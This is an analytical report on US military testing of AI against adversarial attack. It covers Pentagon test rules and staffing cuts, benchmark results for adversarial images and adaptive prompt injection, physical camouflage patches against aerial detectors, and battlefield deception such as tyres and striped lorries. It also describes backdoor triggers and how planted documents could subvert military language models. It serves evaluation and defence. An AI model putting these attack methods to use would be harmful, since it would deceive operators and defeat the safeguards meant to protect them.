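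Models also change after the test. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the defence secretary, warned in the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) that tests tied to fixed programme milestones would fail for AI. It gave three examples:

- Software that recognises major combat vehicles needs few updates, because the vehicles and sensors change slowly. People can check each version, and existing test methods are generally adequate.
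- Equipment that counters roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours, because the enemy keeps adapting. Automated tests have to do most of the work while a person reviews the results.
- Electronic warfare equipment that learns during a battle changes too fast for anyone to check. Testers can only examine beforehand the limits placed on its inputs and outputs.

The board was probably too optimistic about the vehicles. A new tank takes years to build, but a crew can repaint an existing one in an afternoon. The board itself described manipulating a sensor's input as a modern form of camouflage, and an opponent who used it could adapt as quickly as the bomb-makers.

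Backdoors are even harder to test for, because the model behaves normally until the opponent shows it the trigger. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study of Air Force testing, concludes that testers cannot try every possible trigger. They can plant their own backdoor, trigger it, and see whether monitoring software detects the model's misbehavior. This tests the monitoring software but does not show that the model is free of an opponent's backdoor.

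Ordinary tests still help somewhat against attacks. If poisoned data lower a model's general performance, a test on data held out of training may reveal the drop. Testers can also repeat any attack that a red team has already found. The committee added that conventional intrusions often matter more than the new kinds of attack, and it regarded strong cyber defence as the first line of protection. However, cyber defence does not prevent camouflage and deception, which require no intrusion.

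### What the annual reports cover

DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 reports that the office had 265 systems under its oversight and published evaluations of 29 that year. Of the 28 whose testing it judged, it found the testing adequate for 18, partly adequate for four and inadequate for six. One cause of the shortfalls was that some systems were not tested against all relevant threats, including familiar ones such as cyber attack and electronic interference. Of the 11 systems whose survivability it could assess, the office rated three survivable, two partly survivable and six not survivable.

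AI appears in that summary mainly as a subject for new rules and as a tool for testers. One group used it to predict how weapon fragments penetrate targets, and another was starting to use it to model enemy electronic warfare. DOT&E was also working with Britain on ways to validate AI-enabled systems. Bertuca (2025) writes in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that DOT&E acknowledged elsewhere in the report that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and other new technologies.

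The fiscal 2025 report assesses programmes individually, but their titles rarely show whether they use AI. The Army's entries include drones launched from aircraft, an augmented-reality headset and command-post software, and the Navy's include the MQ-25 tanker drone. Any of these could use machine learning or only older, rule-based software. The ten department-wide programmes with their own entries include the F-35 fighter and a health records system, but not Maven, the AI-enabled decision tool.

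Neither the fiscal 2024 summary nor the introduction and resources chapter of the fiscal 2025 report mentions any test in which a team deliberately attacked an AI model. DOT&E would likely use these parts to report problems that affect many programmes, so it probably had no broad set of publishable results on attacks against AI. A single programme could still have had such a test.

Because of secrecy, readers can't tell whether a system passed an attack test, failed one or never had one. In fiscal 2024, for example, DOT&E produced a classified assessment of missile defence.

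DOT&E also reviews only some programmes. Many new ones take the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototyping and fielding. In fiscal 2024, 97 programmes had approval to use it. DOT&E reviewed 45 of their test strategies and found eight inappropriate, mainly because the programmes had too little money or equipment for realistic tests. It did not review the other 52, because the strategies were unfinished or the programmes had not made them available. DOT&E is particularly likely to miss AI that is bought quickly.

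### What DOT&E wants for its test ranges

Testers need stand-ins for the enemy, which the military calls threat surrogates. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the fiscal 2025 report, lists those the armed forces lack.

| Area | Example of what DOT&E wants |
|---|---|
| Air | Aircraft with the radars and jammers of modern enemy fighters |
| Sea | A moving target that imitates a diesel-electric submarine |
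| Land | Lasers and microwave weapons like those of an equal opponent |
| Space | Stand-ins for threats in low, medium and geostationary orbits |
| Cyber | Realistic target networks and opposing forces |
| Attacks on AI models | Nothing listed |

Cost may explain some of the gap in the last row, but not all of it. The chapter is largely about expensive equipment, and a team can attack a model with a laptop and a printed pattern, but DOT&E also asked for computer models and specialist skills. It may also regard attacks on AI as part of cyber testing, although some of them, such as repainting a tank, involve no computer intrusion.

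Elsewhere in the chapter, DOT&E asks for people with expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the "performance and risk" of AI-enabled systems. Risk could include deliberate attack, but the request is mainly about handling large amounts of data. DOT&E also wants cyber test teams to learn more about AI-based attack and defence, which means using AI against networks.

DOT&E's request for a synthetic range, which would test autonomous systems by connecting real hardware or software to a simulated battlefield, is more promising. A red team could use it to try thousands of paint patterns for less than the cost of a few days of outdoor testing, then test the best ones on a real range. This would work only if the simulated images resembled what the drone's camera sees. DOT&E asked for the range to be credible and operationally representative, but did not mention using it for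 attacks on AI.

In a request about enemy air defences, DOT&E asks for movable dummy vehicles with the right coatings and reflectivity, and with the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. Testers could learn something useful about evasion by pointing an AI-enabled drone at these dummies. But typical camouflage is meant to hide vehicles from people and ordinary sensors, so a drone that passed this test might still fail against patterns that an opponent chose to fool its model.

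Imitating an enemy can be slow even when the threat is well understood. Some recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. Imitating attacks on AI would require similar intelligence, since testers have to judge what an opponent knows about a system and which tricks it could use in battle.

### What the rules require

CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, told testers in a presentation that Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

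The main rule is DOT&E's AI manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It applies to operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. *DoD Manual 5000.99* (Department of Defense, 2024), on whether systems survive attack, took effect the same day.

| Rule or guidance | Relevant wording | Is an attack on the AI model required? |
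|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | DOT&E evaluates whether testing covered realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action" | Not by name |
| AI manual, general methods | Testing "will involve" scientific methods to measure a model's performance, with robustness to adversarial inputs as an example | Arguably |
| AI manual, tests of the model | These "may include" performance under adversarial attack | No |
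| Survivability manual | Tests have to use relevant threats, with "AI-based threats" as an example | Not by name |
| 2025 guidebook | Guidance for developmental testers | No, because it is only advice |

The AI manual's first passage is the strongest, but it still leaves testers a lot of discretion. Robustness appears in brackets after accuracy, precision and recall. A strict DOT&E official could insist on measuring it, but a programme manager in a hurry could treat it as one possible measure among several and cite the later passage's optional wording in support. Neither passage defines how strong the attacks should be or how well the system has to perform.

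Two other requirements would help. Testers must evaluate the consequences of a system's vulnerabilities after developers integrate the model, which could show whether a crew notices a mistake in time. They also need independent test data that the developers never see, so that nobody can tune the model to the test. That data must allow for false or erroneous inputs, but erroneous data are different from inputs carefully designed to mislead.

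The manual doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DOT&E planned to add them when test methods matured. The manual therefore leaves out the most obvious targets for prompt injection, including the language models in GenAI.mil.

The survivability manual requires teams to repeat co-operative tests, in which they work with a system's owners to find weaknesses, for each major purchasing decision. Whether they repeat adversarial tests depends on how the Pentagon is buying the system. A retrained model could therefore reach the next decision without a new adversarial test.

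The 2025 guidebook's executive summary emphasises four new approaches for developmental testers:

- joining a project early
- using formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous checks of a system
- making sure that requirements are testable
- helping to shape how the system will be used

The four do not include attack testing. Formal methods come closest to solving the worst-case problem, because a proof can cover every input within a defined range. But that range has to include what the opponent will do, and nobody has a mathematical description of every way to disguise a tank.

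DOT&E can approve exceptions to its AI manual for the systems it oversees, and the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive the manual too. DOT&E said in the fiscal 2025 report that it would "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy and manuals to support faster purchasing. The new versions could make attack tests mandatory or remove the little that the current text requires.

### Two earlier studies and what followed

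The National Academies study and the Defense Science Board's report came out before these rules. The National Academies committee wanted the Air Force to imitate an opponent's actions throughout a model's life, including during retraining. Red teams would search for attacks, and testers would use the successful ones to check the defences. The committee expected attacks on AI to develop much as cyber attacks had in the early 2000s, with rapid change at first, followed by broader defences and more consistent policy.

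A year later, in an August 2024 report, the Defense Science Board called for continuous monitoring, AI systems that recognise unfamiliar inputs, and a yearly assessment of whether the Pentagon had enough capacity to test its AI. It also warned that the many possible ways to attack an AI system affected the kind of testing required.

The Pentagon responded to some of this fairly quickly, at least in its written guidance. The AI manual followed within four months of the board's report, and the guidebook came out in February 2025. The Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook for autonomous systems in September, and by early March 2026 it had also issued a manual on developmental cyber testing (Jamison, 2026). The cyber manual could protect AI indirectly, given how much the National Academies committee relied on cyber defence. DARPA's SABER programme began work on a red team in the same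 period.

Continuous testing has made less visible progress. In December 2025, GAO was still recommending that the Pentagon's test policies require repeated testing and regular user feedback. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five, and rejected one. DOT&E's resources chapter lists many shortages but does not provide the yearly measurement of AI test capacity that the board wanted.

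### The cut to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025, while testers were still adjusting to the new rules, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law and to cut its staff. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and the order left it with 30.

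Other counts of the staff before the cut are lower. In Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, a defence official put the staff at 82 civilians and 12 military members. The breakdown of authorised civilian posts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 in May 2025.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
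| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The difference between 89 and 126 may be partly due to a closed directorate that has no row of its own in GAO's table. It handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and its loss probably matters more for AI than any other part of the reorganisation. Its deputy director and DOT&E's chief learning and AI officer were among the sponsors of the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a research project on how to test AI and other systems that keep changing. Some of the directorate's people may have moved to other parts of the office.

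The cyber and space teams recovered best. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes them as two new units that gained staff faster than most of the office. The space and strategic warfare area was new, but DOT&E was already running the Cyber Assessment Program in fiscal 2024. By January 2026 the cyber programme was almost back to its old size, while land warfare had about a quarter of its former posts. Cyber staff help protect AI from intruders, but they help less when an opponent tries to deceive a ground vehicle or drone through its camera, which would more naturally be the land team's concern.

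#### Reasons for the cut

Hegseth wrote that the functions he was eliminating did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, the Pentagon also said that the change would return DOT&E to its oversight role and show greater trust in the services. This argument has some merit, since the services carry out the operational tests and can continue to do so with fewer officials above them. DOT&E's leaders argued in the fiscal 2025 report that combining separate rounds of testing would reveal weaknesses earlier, when they are cheaper to fix.

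The department expected to save $300 million a year, or more than $3 million for each post removed, so most of the saving must have come from something other than salaries. DOT&E had spent much of its money on outside research organisations, contractors and universities, and Hegseth ended contractor support within seven days. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts affected "maybe 250 testers". He was presumably including contractors, because the entire civilian staff was smaller than that.

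#### What GAO found

GAO concluded in June 2026 that the reductions limited how deeply and how widely DOT&E could oversee testing. Remaining staff had more programmes to follow, and some had to assess unfamiliar kinds of weapon. They told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded shortcomings. Stopping a support contract had also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure offices made work on classified programmes harder.

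Staff mentioned gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which could also affect counter-AI because the two fields overlap. GAO's summary doesn't separately assess the office's ability to test AI. Its evidence on the danger to troops is largely what DOT&E's staff expected, and it reports no case in which the cuts let a dangerous flaw through.

The number of systems under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of the decrease was routine, because programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. DOT&E dropped others because it decided it no longer needed to watch them.

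The middle tier remains the largest opening for untested AI. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110, according to Defense News. DOT&E staff feared that the services would use the middle tier to avoid legally required tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such programmes. Congress also ordered DOT&E to report on how the reorganisation affected testing within 60 days of the fiscal 2026 spending act becoming law. DOT&E had not submitted the report by May 2026.

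## What experiments and battlefield use show

The Pentagon's testing offices have published almost nothing about attacks on military AI, so outsiders have to judge these attacks from civilian experiments and a few field reports. The experiments measure effects precisely, but usually on models that no army uses, and the field reports, which involve real troops and weapons, almost never include measurements.

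### Image recognition under attack

Researchers usually compare attack-resistant image models on a public leaderboard called RobustBench. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes and lorries. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks.

For each image *x*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that makes the model misclassify *x* + *δ*. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 8/255 of its brightness range, or about 3 per cent, which people hardly notice. A model's accuracy under attack is the share of images it still classifies correctly.

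| Test | Limit per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unprotected model | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, best protected model | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), best protected model | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), best protected model | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from the leaderboard as of April 2026. Defence has clearly improved, since a well-known 2018 model scores 44.04 per cent on the same test. But the best model still gets about one attacked image in four wrong, and results on the harder 100-class task show that protection weakens quickly when there are more classes to tell apart.

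Bunzel notes in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these results may not be the best available. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), for example, claims an ImageNet result 11.4 percentage points above the previous record.

Scores can also fall after publication, because a stronger attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. One CIFAR-10 model initially scored 75.28 per cent, which would have put it at the top, but a stronger attack cut the figure to 73.10 per cent. Four published defences near the bottom of the RobustBench list get fewer than 2 per cent of attacked images right.

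Protection also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 protected models with unprotected ones. On average, the protected models scored 7.6 percentage points lower than unprotected models of the same or a similar design on the main CIFAR-10 test, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. The most robust ImageNet model scores 12.2 points lower than the best unprotected model, which scores 91.0 per cent.

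A simple calculation shows when that price is worth paying. Suppose an opponent attacks a share *q* of the images, and an unprotected ImageNet model gets all of those wrong, as the unprotected CIFAR-10 model does. The protected model is then better overall if

62.12 × *q* > (91.00 − 78.80) × (1 − *q*),

which means *q* has to exceed about 16 per cent. This counts all mistakes equally. In war, the images an opponent bothers to alter are probably the ones that matter most, so an army might reasonably accept the loss at a much lower rate of attack.

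These percentages don't measure the chance that a drone would see through a disguise. The benchmark allows tiny changes to the whole image, whereas paint or netting makes large changes to part of it. The benchmark also assumes the attacker can edit the image after the camera has taken it, which would require breaking into the system.

### Language models under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two published defences against prompt injection, both of which change the instructions a model receives. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1 per cent, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Human participants in a red-teaming exercise also produced 265 successful attacks against one defence and 178 against the other.

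Running known attacks is the obvious first step in military testing, and a hurried programme office may stop there. Such an office would have recorded the 1 per cent and concluded that the defence worked.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tested AI models by having other AI models attack them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. It resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but 66 per cent when the attacker had its full allowance of queries.

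The success rates of 95 per cent and 34 per cent, a year apart, aren't directly comparable. The first is for defences added to a model, the second is for the most robust model itself, and the attackers were different. The later researchers also complained that earlier adaptive attacks were hard to reproduce, which makes progress difficult to measure.

In a smaller trial, the same team used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini Flash 3.6 with the extra protections that Google's cloud service provides. Limited to 25 queries, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5 per cent). This result can't be compared directly with the other figures either, but it suggests that a layered commercial product can stop most attacks from an opponent who gets only a few tries.

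An opponent of the Pentagon might get many tries. GenAI.mil runs on commercial models, so an opponent could test a document on the public version of the same model before planting it. The test would be imperfect because the Pentagon's version may have different settings and filters, but planting several documents could make up for a low success rate. If each of five documents independently had a 13 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 per cent.

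The harm would depend on what the model is allowed to do. An injected instruction might spoil a summary that a person then checks, or misdirect an agent that can send messages and change files. Neither evaluation tested a military system, so their results don't include a rate for one.

### Printed patterns seen from above

Researchers have fooled cameras with physical objects for years. In 2017, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a computer to classify a plastic turtle as a rifle, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translated article from The Economist. Aerial cameras are harder to fool, partly because the object looks small from the air. *CBA* (2023), which proposed a physical attack on aerial detectors, noted that most attacks on them had been digital.

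The most useful outdoor measurements come from Du, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to find cars from above. Using full knowledge of the detector, they computed patterns designed to lower its confidence and printed them on coated paper. One pattern covered much of a car's roof, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car.

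The researchers filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The test used three cars and 7,351 video frames, or about five minutes of film at 25 frames a second. Because neighbouring frames are almost identical, a fairer count of the trials is eleven, the number of separate combinations of car, pattern, light and movement.

| Pattern and scene | Drop in confidence in the computer | Drop outdoors |
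|---|---|---|
| Roof pattern, street, 40 m | 71% | 66% to 80% in six trials |
| Ground strips, street, 40 m | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Roof pattern, car park, 60 m | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The loss of effect outside simulation therefore varied widely. The roof pattern worked about as well on the street as in simulation, but in the car park its average effect fell from 88 to 51 per cent. The strips lost about half of their effect. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that strips are sensitive to small placement errors, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car. The two columns use slightly different calculations, so small differences between them mean little.

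A drop in confidence doesn't always make a detector miss a car. If the detector reports anything it scores above 0.5, it will still report a car whose score falls by 25 per cent, from 0.9 to 0.68. It will miss the car if the score falls by 80 per cent, to 0.18.

#### What the outdoor test leaves open

Du and colleagues simulated rain, snow and fog by computer instead of testing printed patterns in real weather. The simulated weather reduced the attack's effect by roughly ten percentage points. Bad weather also made the detector less accurate in Woo and Lee's simulation, where average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell from 56 to 34 per cent with no pattern on the cars. An army that relies on fog to weaken the camouflage would therefore also have to allow for its detector performing worse.

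Distance is a bigger gap, since nobody in these experiments filmed from above 60 metres. A roof pattern covers fewer pixels as the camera climbs, so the greater height might partly explain the weaker result in the car park, but the camera and the scene were different too.

The researchers also had complete knowledge of the detector they attacked, and they had already photographed the places where they attacked it. An opponent would rarely have both advantages, though it might gain that knowledge by capturing a drone, and it could photograph its own roads and bases in advance.

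Woo and Lee's outdoor figures repeat those of the earlier experiment, so they are not an independent check on the outdoor results. Their computer tests are new. In these, a computed roof pattern cut average precision from 56 to 6 per cent, while a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 per cent. The random pattern, which required no knowledge of the detector, thus achieved nearly three-quarters of the computed pattern's reduction. The computed pattern had a much larger advantage in lowering confidence, which it cut by 73 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the random one.

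Du and colleagues tested only computed patterns outdoors, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from merely covering the roof. A repeat of the experiment that also included a random pattern would help show this. If the random pattern worked nearly as well, an opponent wouldn't need most of the expertise this kind of attack is supposed to require.

### Marines in a cardboard box

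In the best-known story about fooling military AI, US Marines evaded a detection system without using a computed pattern. DARPA engineers had spent six days training the system to recognise people, using a team of Marines. Eight of the Marines then tried to reach it, and it detected none of them, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box while giggling, and another held branches and pretended to be a tree.

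All of this comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst. The earliest public account appears to be a social media post by the journalist Shashank Joshi on 18 January 2023, which PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) reproduces. News sites retold the story before the book came out on 28 February, and changed some details. PetaPixel says the Army was testing security cameras, and Inquirer Technology describes a robot. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* links the system to Squad X, a DARPA programme to give infantry squads a better picture of their surroundings.

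Many articles therefore amount to one source, Scharre. He is credible, but the story is a claim about an exercise, and as far as is known, DARPA has not published test results that would confirm it. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how often the system detected Marines who walked up to it without hiding, because evading it with a cardboard box would be less impressive if it missed a third of them.

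If the account is accurate, the system had probably learned to recognise people by how they look and move when walking, and failed when they looked and moved differently. More training images could help it detect people using each of these disguises, but the Marines needed only a day to think of several. The system was still under development, and its makers were right to let people try to fool it before any unit relied on it.

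### Tyres on bombers

Russia's use of tyres is better documented. A satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base on 28 August 2023 with tyres on its wings and fuselage. A week later, Business Insider's *Russia is piling tires on top of its prized bombers, images show* (2023) called this a possible attempt to trick Ukrainian missiles. The tactic continued and may have spread. DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, described up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base, in October 2024.

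The purpose of the tyres is less certain. Some observers thought they were meant to shield the aircraft from explosions. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* considered it more likely that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with a stored image, and pointed to Russian warships with paint schemes that seemed intended to do the same. A Russian aviation channel later posted a picture of a tyre-covered Su-34 strike aircraft without explaining the tyres.

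Many people think a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, settled why Russia puts tyres on its aircraft. At a public discussion in September 2024, she said that many computer vision models struggle to identify a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented her remark as confirmation of its theory, while The Defense Post (2024) wrote only that the tyres were probably meant to confuse such weapons.

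Business Insider quotes Moore calling the tyres the "classic unclassified example" of a general weakness in computer vision. In the quoted remarks, she did not describe a test or a failed strike. Her job makes her opinion worth considering, and she may have known more than she could discuss in public, but no public account identifies a weapon that missed a bomber because of tyres.

It isn't clear that the Russian practice of covering aircraft with tyres is counter-AI. Oleniak reports in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* that the tyres may be meant to change the aircraft's heat signature, since the Storm Shadow cruise missile compares a thermal image with a reference model of its target. That kind of matching doesn't require machine learning, so a countermeasure against it would be ordinary deception, although the same tyres might also confuse a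 drone with a trained model on board.

### Striped lorries in Ukraine

In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military lorries with bold black and white stripes. Ukraine had been stepping up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Some of the drones were American-made Hornets, which reportedly cost $6,000 each and can finish an attack by themselves once an operator has picked a target.

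Outside experts gave the explanation reported in the press. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint makes a lorry look unlike the images in the model's training data. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the paint. Photographs soon showed a lorry with swirls instead of stripes.

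Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that develops military technology, came closest to confirming the purpose of the striped paint. Its spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians were constantly testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was adapting too, but he declined to give details. A spokesperson later said that Ukraine was adapting faster, according to Infobae. The striped lorries exist and were probably painted for the suspected purpose, but the paint's effect is unknown. Brave1 is unlikely to admit that its drones are missing striped lorries, and Russia has not published a count of strikes on striped and plain ones.

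Most combat drones in mid-2026 still had a human pilot, whom stripes would hardly fool. Brave1 also said that a human authorises every strike. The operator can refuse to attack if the AI mistakes a school bus for an army lorry, but may never see an army lorry that the AI fails to notice, especially when watching several drones at once. Stripes could therefore save a lorry even under strict human control if the AI does the searching.

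Russia has also painted some of its drones with dazzling patterns, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. Again, the evidence doesn't include any measurement of whether this worked.

### Where the techniques stand

The maturity scale doesn't grade how well a method works, which makes the battlefield cases awkward to place.

| Technique | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
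| Small pixel changes against image models | 3, working tool | Anyone can download the attack software |
| Training image models to resist them | 3, working tool | Protected models are available, but none is fully robust |
| Prompt injection | 3, working tool | Automated attackers exist, and people also succeed by hand |
| Defences against prompt injection | 3, working tool | Commercial services include them, but adaptive attacks still get through |
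| Printed patterns against aerial detectors | 3, working tool | A second team has reused the method, but nobody tried it on a complete military system |
| Simple disguises against a people detector | 4, field test | Marines reportedly beat the whole system outdoors |
| Tyres and stripes | In wartime use, but without the measured trial that step 4 needs | Crews apply them to real aircraft and lorries |

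Attack and defence are level on most of these rows, even though attacks usually win in the experiments. Defenders have tools, but they give only partial protection. The crudest methods are the most widely used in the field, because a soldier can use a cardboard box or a tin of paint without waiting for a research programme.

### Do attacks work outside the laboratory?

People who think the gap is urgent can point to how little some attacks require, such as the Marines' attack, which reportedly took a day and some cardboard. In simulation, random patterns caused much of the damage. Repainting a lorry is probably quicker than collecting thousands of new images and retraining a model. The defender may also lose several chances to strike before noticing the problem.

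Some evidence also supports the view that modest spending is sensible. Ground strips lost about half their effect outdoors, the outdoor tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, and the highest camera was at 60 metres. Disguises also become less effective once they are common enough to enter the training data. Russia and Ukraine have had strong incentives to fool each other's weapons since 2022, yet the public record contains no confirmed case of a pattern defeating an AI-guided weapon.

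A Russian driver's survival is weak evidence that the stripes on his vehicle work, because he can't tell whether the drone misread them, ran out of battery or hit a better target. The Ukrainians might know, but they have good reason not to say.

The case for urgency is much better supported for language models. Hidden text reaches a model exactly as written, unaffected by fog, distance or a poor camera. An attacker's main practical obstacles are getting the text to the right model and guessing what protections surround it. The laboratory rates are therefore a better guide to real danger for GenAI.mil than the outdoor patch results are for drones.

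For cameras, the modest reading is probably right about patterns computed for a particular model. It is less convincing about an appearance that is merely unfamiliar, which takes no knowledge of the model to create and can be changed when it stops working. This matters more as armies leave more of the searching to AI, and in Ukraine AI's share is likely to grow as drones multiply.

The physical evidence is also too thin to support firm confidence either way. It comes largely from three cars, one old detector and a few stories. DARPA's field tests under SABER could settle some of this, but cheaper trials are possible in the meantime. Du and colleagues needed printed paper, a camera and a commercial drone, and they listed flight approval and staff time among the reasons they couldn't try more combinations. An army has its own airspace, drones and vehicles, so it could repeat their test at several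 heights, in real rain, with random patterns and with detectors the attackers had never seen.

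## What experts and practitioners say about the gap

Some officials and advisers have seen test results they can't publish, so their opinions may add to the thin public record. Opinions on the gap come from one commission that took evidence, several surveys of people who build or protect AI, and individual officials. Few of these sources include a number, and even fewer include one they collected themselves.

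### A commission that wanted speed and protection

All 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, nominated by Congress and the executive branch, agreed on its March 2021 final report. The report's chapter *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* concludes that, with rare exceptions, those who built and fielded AI had treated protecting it as "an afterthought", and that research on how to do so was underfunded. The commissioners also saw no uniform effort to protect AI across the national security agencies.

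The published evidence for this judgement is slight. The chapter gives two figures, neither of them about armed forces: less than 1 per cent of AI research funding went to security (a figure given only in a footnote), and only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to protect their machine learning. The commissioners may have heard more in private, but readers can't check that.

The same commissioners wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* says the Pentagon lagged far behind private companies, and asks for at least $8 billion a year for AI research and development, up from about $1.5 billion at the time. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says the country "must act now to field AI systems". The commissioners saw no conflict between the two aims. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argues that leaders won't adopt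 AI, and operators won't use it, if it fails unpredictably. If so, better testing would speed up adoption.

| NSCAI's recommendation | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A framework for how opponents could attack key AI systems | Partly done: NIST published its taxonomy in 2025, and Congress ordered a Pentagon security policy |
| Dedicated red teams that many AI developers could use | Begun: SABER's contracts started in February 2026, but no permanent team is publicly known |
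| New test methods, tools and ranges at the Pentagon | Partly done: manuals and guidebooks appeared in 2024 and 2025, but DOT&E then lost about half its posts |
| More federal research on AI security and robustness | Some programmes exist, but no total is public |
| $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research | Not done: the request for fiscal 2027 was $2.2 billion, possibly on a different definition |

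The commission didn't necessarily cause these steps. In *AI Security*, an excerpt from their 2023 book on attacks against AI, Siva Kumar and Anderson credit it with more than 19 provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2021. That act became law two months before the commission's final report, so the provisions must have come from its earlier reports. The two also credit the commission with winning more resources for Jane Pinelis, who led AI testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later part of CDAO.

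Siva Kumar and Anderson thought that very few government bodies or companies had invested in securing AI. The excerpt gives $740.5 million as the amount Congress authorised for defence programmes in 2021. This must be an error for $740.5 billion, the size of the whole defence bill, and it does not show how much went to AI security.

### The 28 organisations

The commission's "three of 28" figure comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), a study by Microsoft employees Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues. At each organisation, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though sometimes one person held both roles. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and banking, where organisations would be expected to take security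 seriously.

Three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said they did not, and the other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction counts those three as no when it says that 25 of 28 lacked the right tools, and NSCAI's wording does the same.

This hardly changes the percentage, since 22 of 25 is 88 per cent and 25 of 28 is 89 per cent. It matters more when applying the figure to defence, because the sample contained four government bodies and at most one of them answered the question. The study therefore provides evidence about companies but almost none about whether governments protect their AI.

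Other answers suggest few organisations had started work on defending their models. Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular software libraries for building models already resisted attack.

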